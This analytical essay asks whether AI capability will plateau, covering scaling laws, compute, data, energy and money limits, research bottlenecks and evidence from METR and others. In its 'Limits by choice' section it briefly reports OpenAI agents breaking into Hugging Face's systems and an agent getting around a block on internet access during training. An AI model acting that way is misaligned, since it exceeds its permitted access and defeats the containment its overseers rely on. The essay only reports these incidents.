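A scaling law is a curve that researchers fit to the results of past training runs. It relates a model's error in predicting text to its size, the amount of training text or the computing power that training took. A simple version for computing power *C* is

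error = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*E* is the error that no model can remove, because even a perfect model can't predict with certainty how a sentence will end. The rest of the error is reducible, and the exponent *α* controls how quickly it falls.

Suppose that *α* is 0.05. To halve the reducible error, a developer needs 2^(1/0.05) = 2²⁰, or about a million times as much computing power. If computing power grows fivefold a year, reaching that level takes 8.6 years. If better algorithms also triple the effectiveness of each unit of computing every year, it takes about 5 years. The result is very sensitive to *α*. If *α* were 0.1, about a thousand times as much computing power would be enough, and fivefold annual growth would provide it in 4.3 years, even without better algorithms.

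The table shows a hypothetical training run that costs $1 billion and draws 100 megawatts today. It assumes an exponent of 0.05, and that computing per dollar and per unit of electricity grows by 40 per cent a year.

| To halve the reducible error | Computing power alone | With better algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 8.6 years | 5.1 years |
| Increase in computing power | 1,050,000-fold | 3,800-fold |
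| Cost of one run | $58 trillion | $680 billion |
| Electricity | 5,800 gigawatts | 68 gigawatts |

Nobody could pay for the run in the middle column, which would cost about half of what the world economy produces in a year and draw more electricity than the world generates. The run in the last column would be extraordinarily expensive but perhaps not impossible. On these assumptions, developers can't keep scaling for long unless their algorithms keep improving too. In *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, Beren (2026) also warns from experience of training models that scaling takes more than making a model bigger and giving it more computing power.

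### Prediction error is not capability

Halving a model's error doesn't make it twice as capable. *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?* (Rushing and Gomez-Lavin, 2024) separates the claim that error falls predictably with computing power from the claim that new abilities appear as error falls. It argues that researchers can test only the first, because the second doesn't specify which abilities will appear or when.

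On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures that bear on both claims. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported how well the company's successive base models predict text. Base models have had their basic training on text but no reinforcement learning. His measure, log-perplexity, is the average of −ln *p* over all the tokens in a test, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower value means better prediction. The test text is a fixed snapshot of OpenAI's own code, kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

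GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and a recent model about 0.76. These scores mean that the typical probability of the correct token rose from 37 per cent to 47 per cent. The gain compounds with each token, so a typical passage of 100 tokens became about ten billion times more probable. Much of any program, such as closing brackets, is also easy to predict, so a small change in the average can come from a large improvement on the few hard tokens.

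Pachocki writes that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics once the score fell to about 0.76. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.7 but doesn't know what they will be. This is the weakness Rushing and Gomez-Lavin identified. The lower score may not have led to the mathematical results, either. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, TheZvi asks how much of the correlation comes from everything improving over time.

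The scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, and then improved a great deal from GPT-5.3 onwards. OpenAI's figures therefore fit Ilya Sutskever's remark in 2024 that the gains from pre-training had levelled off. But METR's time horizon grew from minutes to hours over roughly the same period, largely because companies trained models to reason, which doesn't lower perplexity. The stall in pre-training was temporary and didn't cause a general plateau in capability.

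The figures have weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured the scores produced the shape of the curve, though TheZvi doubts it. During the flat period, OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens, and the scores may not correct for that. The value of *E* for this code is also unknown. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 would have removed 23 per cent of the reducible error if *E* were zero, but 59 per cent if it were 0.6, leaving much less to gain.

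### Running short of text

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that people had published the equivalent of about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, and that developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Developers with more computing power usually use it to train larger models on more text, so the text they need grows roughly with the square root of computing power. For example, a company that trains on 30 trillion tokens could use ten times as much text before running out, which would take a hundredfold increase in computing power. At fivefold growth a year, that takes less than three years.

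Developers can train on the same text more than once, buy private archives or add video. They can also have models write new training text, but the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, finds that such synthetic data is still not replacing real data in pre-training. According to an older post from the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, few fields are likely to allow the kind of self-training that worked for AlphaGo, though code may be an exception.

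Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers needs much less human text, so a shortage of text would probably first slow progress on tasks that require judgement, while AI continued to improve at programming and mathematics. The shortage would limit present methods rather than learning in general, since a child learns to talk from far fewer words than any large language model does.

### Chips, electricity and money

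According to *The Year AI Went Industrial*, a summary of the State of AI Report 2025, the main barriers have shifted from technical problems to capital, politics and physics.

The best-known limit on chips is the end of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors you can buy for a given price doubles about every two years. According to the magazine Asterisk, this trend has either stalled already or will soon reach physical limits, depending on the measure. But growing fivefold a year means growing 25-fold in two years, and Moore's law would provide only a doubling. Companies have to get the rest by buying more chips, designing chips specifically for AI or running them for longer. The end of Moore's law would therefore slow growth but not stop it.

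The number of chips that factories can make probably matters more. Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, roughly doubled its revenue in the year to July 2026, according to Fortune. If spending on chips doubles every year and each dollar buys 40 per cent more computing, the world's total AI computing power grows 2.8-fold a year. If the largest training run uses 5 per cent of that total today and each year's run is five times larger than the last, a single run would need all of the world's AI chips in about five years.

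Memory could be a bottleneck too. A chip needs fast memory to hold the model's numbers and its record of the text it is working on, and only three companies make most of this memory. Engineers can reduce the memory needed by storing each number with fewer digits. Most advanced chips come from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, according to *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*, Mint's summary of the *AI Index Report*. A war over Taiwan could suddenly stop the growth of computing power.

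AI data centres can now draw 29.6 gigawatts, which Mint compares to New York's peak demand. Under the table's assumptions, a single training run would need that much power in about four and a half years. Companies can build their own power stations or spread a run over several sites, but power stations and transmission lines take years to build, and neighbours may object. *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) reports that US voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures in November. Limited electricity supply seems more likely to delay growth and raise its cost than to stop it at a particular level.

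Money may run out sooner. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend a total of about $725 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware. Landymore cites a Morgan Stanley projection that building AI data centres will cost $2.9 trillion by 2028. He also quotes the technology analyst Benedict Evans, who calls the sums large but not impossible, since oil and gas companies spend about $600 billion a year. But oil companies know that people will buy their oil. Stanford HAI estimates that by early 2026 generative AI was worth $172 billion a year to US consumers on top of what they paid for it, but AI companies don't receive that value as revenue, so they can't use it to pay for data centres.

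Investors could also withdraw suddenly. Yoshua Bengio told the Guardian that many of the people investing trillions in AI expect advances to continue at about the current pace, and that there could be a financial crash if progress stalled. Even a slowdown might frighten investors, and the loss of funding would slow progress further. This limit would be financial rather than technical, and funding could return, as it did after both AI winters.

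### Paying for longer runs

Companies can also improve results by letting a trained model work longer on each task. They pay for training once, but they pay for this extra work every time someone uses the model.

OpenAI's attempt on the Navier–Stokes problem cost an estimated $10 million, about $11 for each hour an agent worked. A company will pay that for a famous theorem, but few people would pay millions to have an agent plan a conference. Subscribers may also be getting more computing than they pay for. SemiAnalysis, a research firm quoted by TheZvi, estimates that Anthropic's $200-a-month plan allows up to $11,726 of use at the prices programmers pay. Anthropic isn't necessarily losing money on the plan, because those prices include a profit margin and most subscribers won't use their full allowance. But if heavy use became normal, companies would have to ration it, raise prices or make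 the models cheaper to run.

High running costs mainly limit adoption. They would limit capability only if the hardest tasks needed so much computing that nobody could afford a single attempt.

### Is scaling running out?

Since 2014, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) has asked a panel of experts to assess the field every five years. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) reports that the 2026 panel concluded that scaling had powered the main advances in generative AI but "is running into data and compute constraints". Constantin explains that new, high-quality data is scarce and computing for the largest models costs too much. She adds that the panel described AI as "not yet paying its way" and found no sign of its economic impact in national statistics or company returns.

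The panel expects developers to change methods, relying more on smarter algorithms, smaller models and longer reasoning. It doesn't predict a plateau, so the headline about "running out of road" overstates its conclusion. It wrote that if the current pace continues, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did, and warned that its report would be out of date by the time anyone read it. The figures OpenAI published twelve days later show base models improving faster in 2026 than in the previous three years. OpenAI credits mainly its long-term research and its investment in computing, so the improvement doesn't show that computing power alone would have been enough.

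Sara Hooker, a computer scientist on the panel, has questioned scaling for longer. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), she asked whether bigger is always better. Her later essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing quickly. Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, sets out some of her evidence. Llama-3 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), outperforms Falcon 180B, which has 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent as many parameters. Hooker found a systematic trend of smaller models outperforming larger ones in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. She also points out that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training error, not how well a model does real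 tasks.

These examples show that size is a poor guide to quality, but they compare newer small models with older large ones. To show that scale no longer helps, Hooker would need small models that match large ones built with the same methods. Parameter count also isn't the same as computing power. AI as Normal Technology noted that developers have been making models smaller and training them for longer. A model with a twentieth of the parameters and four times the training text still takes about a fifth of the computing power to train.

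If small models do keep catching up, companies that spend the most may lose their advantage. WIRED's *The AI Industry's Scaling Obsession Is Headed for a Cliff* describes an MIT study that combined scaling laws with improvements in efficiency. One of its researchers, Neil Thompson, expects the gap between giant models and more modest ones to start narrowing within five to ten years. AI would still be improving, since the modest models would be getting better. Hooker's argument therefore weakens the case for the companies' spending plans more than it weakens the case that capability will grow.

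There is also direct evidence against a plateau so far. Stanford HAI finds that training compute is still rising and that benchmark scores in language, reasoning, coding and mathematics rose in 2025. It warns that people increasingly question those benchmarks' reliability, but the machine proofs of 2026 don't depend on benchmarks.

### Limits by choice

Developers can also stop training before they run out of resources. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI also held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In September, an agent in a training run got around a block on internet access, and OpenAI said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India.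 Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

The pauses don't seem to have held OpenAI back for long. By early December it had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which TheZvi calls the latest frontier model. A pause at one company also doesn't stop its competitors, so several proposals aim to slow all developers together. In June, Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* reported Anthropic's call for the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September that developers must "pace the frontier", and has since set out a five-part plan for legislation. But TheZvi points out that, in the document it published before selling shares, Anthropic says this call "does not describe our own model development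 or release timelines".

Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits for perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until people can monitor AI behaviour better. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not set a first limit or a date. Most companies' scores are not directly comparable. Microsoft has published a comparable score of 0.819 for one of its base models, because it had access to OpenAI's test data and splits text into tokens in the same way. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) found no sign in OpenAI's post that any other developer had agreed to the limits.

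Even an agreed limit on perplexity would have permitted almost all of OpenAI's progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, because the scores hardly changed. The "other measurements" would have to cover what models gain from reasoning and reinforcement learning.

If governments enforced a long pause, AI capability would level off, but growth could resume as soon as the pause ended. People who expect a plateau because machines lack creativity would have predicted it correctly but been wrong about its cause.

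### A slowdown or a plateau, and at what level

Suppose time horizons now double every four months. At that rate, they would grow 512-fold in three years. If shortages stretched the doubling time to a year, they would grow only eightfold. Many companies would miss their projections badly, but if AI systems could handle eight-hour tasks at the start, they could handle 64-hour tasks by the end. Shortages of electricity or chips seem more likely to cause this kind of slowdown than a plateau, because companies can usually get more of both by waiting or paying more.

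AI would plateau below human level only if developers ran out of resources, and of ways to use them better, before it matched skilled people. Physics doesn't make this inevitable, since a human brain runs on only about 20 watts, less than many light bulbs. But current methods are far less efficient than brains, and investors could give up before anyone finds better ones.

AI capability could also stop growing at different levels in different kinds of work. AI has already found proofs that specialists had failed to find for decades, but OpenAI's researchers still choose research directions better than their agents do. A shortage of human text could make this difference last, because AI can keep improving at mathematics through automatic checks, but mostly can't improve its judgement that way.

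AI might instead level off far above human ability in every kind of work. Some plateau is almost certain eventually, because the supply of energy and materials is finite. A prediction that AI will plateau therefore means little unless it includes a level and a rough date. For example, a plateau would not protect people's jobs if AI reached it only after it could do every job better than they could.

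## Would a lack of original ideas stop AI from improving further?

AI developers need new ideas as well as chips, electricity and money. Someone had to invent the transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, and someone may have to invent its replacement. If machines can't supply such ideas, progress will depend on human researchers, however many chips companies buy. Some people conclude that AI will plateau.

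A lack of original ideas wouldn't necessarily stop AI from improving, because people produced all the progress in AI before machines could help with the research. Even if AI never contributed an idea, it could keep improving at whatever pace human ideas allow. A lack of original ideas is a better objection to forecasts that AI will soon speed up its own development many times over. Experts disagree about those forecasts. *When AI Builds AI*, a report by Newman, Khan and colleagues on a July 2025 workshop, describes some observers who expect AI to take over AI research completely and others who see it as one more software tool.

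### A cap on the speed-up

Suppose, for illustration, that a research project takes 100 days, of which people spend 20 choosing ideas and 80 writing code, running experiments and analysing results. If AI makes everything except choosing ideas ten times faster, the 80 days shrink to 8 and the project takes 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before. Even if AI did the other work instantly, choosing ideas would still take 20 days, so the project could never go more than 5 times faster.

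Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If a share *s* of the work gets no help and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

The result depends heavily on *s*:

| Share of effort spent choosing ideas | Speed-up if AI does the rest 10 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 | 20 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 5 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 2 |

In each case research ends up faster than before, so progress would plateau only if people's own supply of ideas also dried up. There is some evidence that ideas are getting harder to find. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that research productivity across the economy was halving about every thirteen years before language models gave it a recent boost. A lasting fivefold speed-up would offset about 30 years of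 that decline, or perhaps fewer, because faster research would also use up the easy ideas sooner.

The calculation assumes that AI doesn't help with choosing ideas. If AI doubled the speed of that part, the highest possible speed-up in the middle row would rise from 5 to 10. The calculation also assumes that doing more of one kind of work can't compensate for a shortage of another. METR researcher Kwa (2026) considered this question after Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Research output didn't rise eightfold with the code, but he argues that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents alone have more than doubled what each researcher achieves. Others at METR disagree, and his estimate depends on assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be.

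A commenter on Kwa's note pointed out that the eightfold figure is hard to reconcile with a strict bottleneck. If researchers spent half their time on other work that code can't replace, useful code could never more than double. So either the bottleneck isn't strict, coding took up most of the job, or much of the extra code adds little. Another comment supports the last possibility. Its writer can now test more product ideas more quickly, but finds good ones about as often as before.

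### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic provides the best evidence of how far AI can speed up research without doing all of it. METR looked at benchmark scores, which had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and at data on training efficiency and spending on agents. Its staff also held about 15 interviews, as thezvi describes. Overall, METR judged that the company now improves its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though the true figure could easily be 1.3 or 3.

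METR credited AI with most of the acceleration but cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training, according to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. If METR is right on both points, AI has greatly sped up progress while people still supply the most important ideas.

80,000 Hours' *AI is now building AI twice as fast* quotes an Anthropic researcher who credits some very promising directions to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." People still come up with the ideas, but they no longer have to guess in advance which one is worth a week of their time.

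The study also suggests how large the bottleneck might be. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive, while the company's progress roughly doubled. If AI made part of the work 12 times faster and the rest no faster, the formula implies that about 45 per cent of the work got no help, and that total progress could never be more than 2.2 times as fast, however much AI sped up the rest. This is only a rough illustration, since METR considered the staff's estimates very weak evidence. The 45 per cent also may not be the creative part. Researchers have to wait for chips to finish running experiments, and even a brilliant researcher would have to wait as well.

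METR looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute and data, and saw no evidence that any of them would prevent further progress within twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study. A shortage of good ideas would presumably have shown up under algorithms, but thezvi notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the part of the report most relevant to whether ideas are running out.

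The philosopher Toby Ord has questioned the speed-up itself. According to 80,000 Hours, he points out that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump, he thinks the scores show progress only 1.4 times as fast as before. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that METR relied mainly on other evidence, which Anthropic redacted. That may be true, but readers would have to trust METR about that evidence, and the reply doesn't address Ord's reading of the published scores. METR repeated its analysis with different benchmarks, models and statistical methods, and nearly always found a speed-up of about two times.

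Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when measured against other companies' models than against its own past. METR suggests the company may have been catching up with competitors. If so, some of its speed could have come from adopting ideas they had already found, which takes less originality than finding new ones. That part of the speedup would fade once Anthropic had caught up.

METR explained that a clear acceleration would be surprising, given diminishing returns and the dependence of progress on computing power, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews' German repost of its text. The team still disagreed internally, but most of those who worked on the project came to believe that progress had roughly doubled. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has crossed its own threshold of two years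 of progress in one, an admission that commits the company to stricter security.

### Agents on unanswered questions

Modest help from AI might still turn into full automation if agents could do open-ended research alone. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a direct test of this from July, called a shadow evaluation. The agents received the central question of a good unpublished paper, so the answer was unlikely to be in their training text. The researchers who wrote the unpublished paper then graded the agents' work.

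The researchers did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and gave the agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the original authors rejected both results. A run with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on one of the papers ended similarly.

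This is better evidence of a bottleneck in ideas than any benchmark score, but two papers are a small sample. The graders may also have preferred their own approach, since they had spent months on the question. It would help to know how another expert would have done in six days. A person who wrote all the code but made no progress on the question would not seem especially uncreative.

The agents' difficulty may lie less in having new ideas than in knowing which ones will work. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises two studies by Si and colleagues that compared research ideas from language models with ideas from experts. In the first, reviewers rated the models' ideas as more novel, by 5.64 to 4.84. In the second, researchers carried out ideas of both kinds, and reviewers rated how effective they were before and after:

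| Source of the idea | Expected effectiveness | Effectiveness once carried out |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Human expert | 4.83 | 4.78 |

The experts' ideas worked about as well as reviewers had expected, while the models' ideas did worse than expected. The final difference between the two groups could be due to chance, and developers have released much better models since. But the scores for the models' ideas fell by almost two points, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that only asks people whether an AI's idea sounds original.

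Good judgement matters less when ideas are cheap to test. Suppose 10 per cent of an expert's ideas work and each takes $2,000 of the expert's time, while only 2 per cent of a model's ideas work but each costs $10. If a test costs $100, a successful idea costs $21,000 from the expert and $5,500 from the model. If a test costs $1 million, those figures rise to about $10 million and $50 million. With these invented numbers, the model is cheaper only when a test costs less than about $490.

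AI research includes both kinds of test. Agents can try a change to a small network thousands of times, but a company can afford very few full-sized training runs. If AI's judgement stays poor, people will probably keep their advantage longest in deciding what to try at full scale.

### Where past progress came from

A machine that can only adapt existing ideas would be of little use for improving AI if progress had always come from brilliant new ones. The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a public record of every improvement. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set between May 2024 and March 2026. Together, they cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speed-up.

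Shallow and moderate changes, such as adjusting a setting or adapting a known method, accounted for about 21-fold of this. The deeper ideas multiplied the result by only about another 1.5. METR also classified the changes by where they came from:

| Origin of the idea | Contribution to the speed-up |
|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work | 3.0-fold |
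| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold |

The three factors multiply to about 32, which matches the total apart from rounding. Most of the gain therefore came from applying what was already known, but somebody had to invent the imported methods first. One contestant gained 30 per cent by switching to a newly released software library called FlexAttention. Writing the library took a good deal of originality, but switching to it took little. The table shows that unoriginal work can achieve a lot when there is a large stock of ideas to draw on, but not how long the gains would last if nobody added to the stock.

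Contestants came to rely more on their own ideas, as one would expect if they were running out of ideas that were easy to borrow. Only one of the first 20 records used something a contestant had invented, compared with a third of the later records. The early invention was Muon, a training method that companies later adopted for the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Four of the records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR rated none of these contributions as deep, though it found them similar to recent human contributions chosen at random. One agent, Station, noticed that one of the program's settings had no effect, a fault people had missed for months. Finding the fault took patience more than creativity, but fixing it made training faster. METR (2026) warns that reports of such contributions are biased towards successes, so nobody knows how many attempts failed.

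Newer models get further. In August, the AI company Prime Intellect ran a related contest to train a model in as few steps as possible. Claude Fable 5 cut the count from a baseline of 3,290 steps to 2,726 after almost nine days. That closed 82 per cent of the gap to the human record of 2,600, which no model reached. These are the company's own figures, and some of the winning methods may have been in the models' training text.

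There is no correct way to divide the credit for AI's progress between ideas and computing power, because the benefit of each can depend on the other. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, reports that new algorithms introduced from 2012 to 2023 saved more computing the larger the models became. Suppose a new design halves the computing needed to train a small model but cuts it by 90 per cent for a huge one. The design would look like a minor improvement if there were only enough chips to train small models, but the extra chips needed for a huge model would achieve much less without it.

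Progress can continue for some time after the last good idea, because more computing power can make old ideas more useful. It would probably slow down eventually, because each extra chip would achieve less than it would have with a better design. How soon depends on how many underused ideas researchers have already published.

### When a whole field follows one idea

Lu and colleagues worry that AI's success is shrinking this stock. They analysed 7.2 million computer science papers from 1990 to 2025. To measure how evenly researchers spread their attention, they took the ten most distinctive keywords from each abstract and calculated a Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every keyword is equally common and approaches 1 if a few keywords account for almost all uses. The coefficient had been flat for decades, then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 in the eight years after the transformer appeared in 2017.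 About 54 per cent of researchers' moves between subfields were into AI.

Lu and colleagues also tracked when ideas emerged and died out. They counted a noun as an idea once it appeared in at least ten papers in two successive years, and as dead after three years without meeting that standard. AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the transformer each raised the number of ideas the field could sustain. The number of active ideas later fell below that new level, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. The count already seems to be bending downwards after the arrival of large language models, but Lu and colleagues say there is too little data to be sure.

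Nouns are a crude measure of ideas. When researchers settle on one name for something that used to have five, the count falls by four even though no idea has been lost. Companies also keep much of their best work secret, so published papers may poorly reflect what they are trying. And AI improved enormously during the years when attention narrowed. Lu and colleagues could reply that the harm comes later, when the current approach is exhausted and researchers need alternatives that nobody has kept developing. For decades, only a minority of researchers worked on neural networks, which later became the field's dominant approach.

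If that is right, progress might slow because too many people are working on the same thing, whether or not machines are creative. AI agents could help because they can test, with little effort, neglected ideas from old papers that no ambitious researcher would spend a year on. But if thousands of agents run on a few similar models, they could make the problem worse, since they may all pick the same ideas to test, much as the models in the metaphor experiments kept comparing time to a river.
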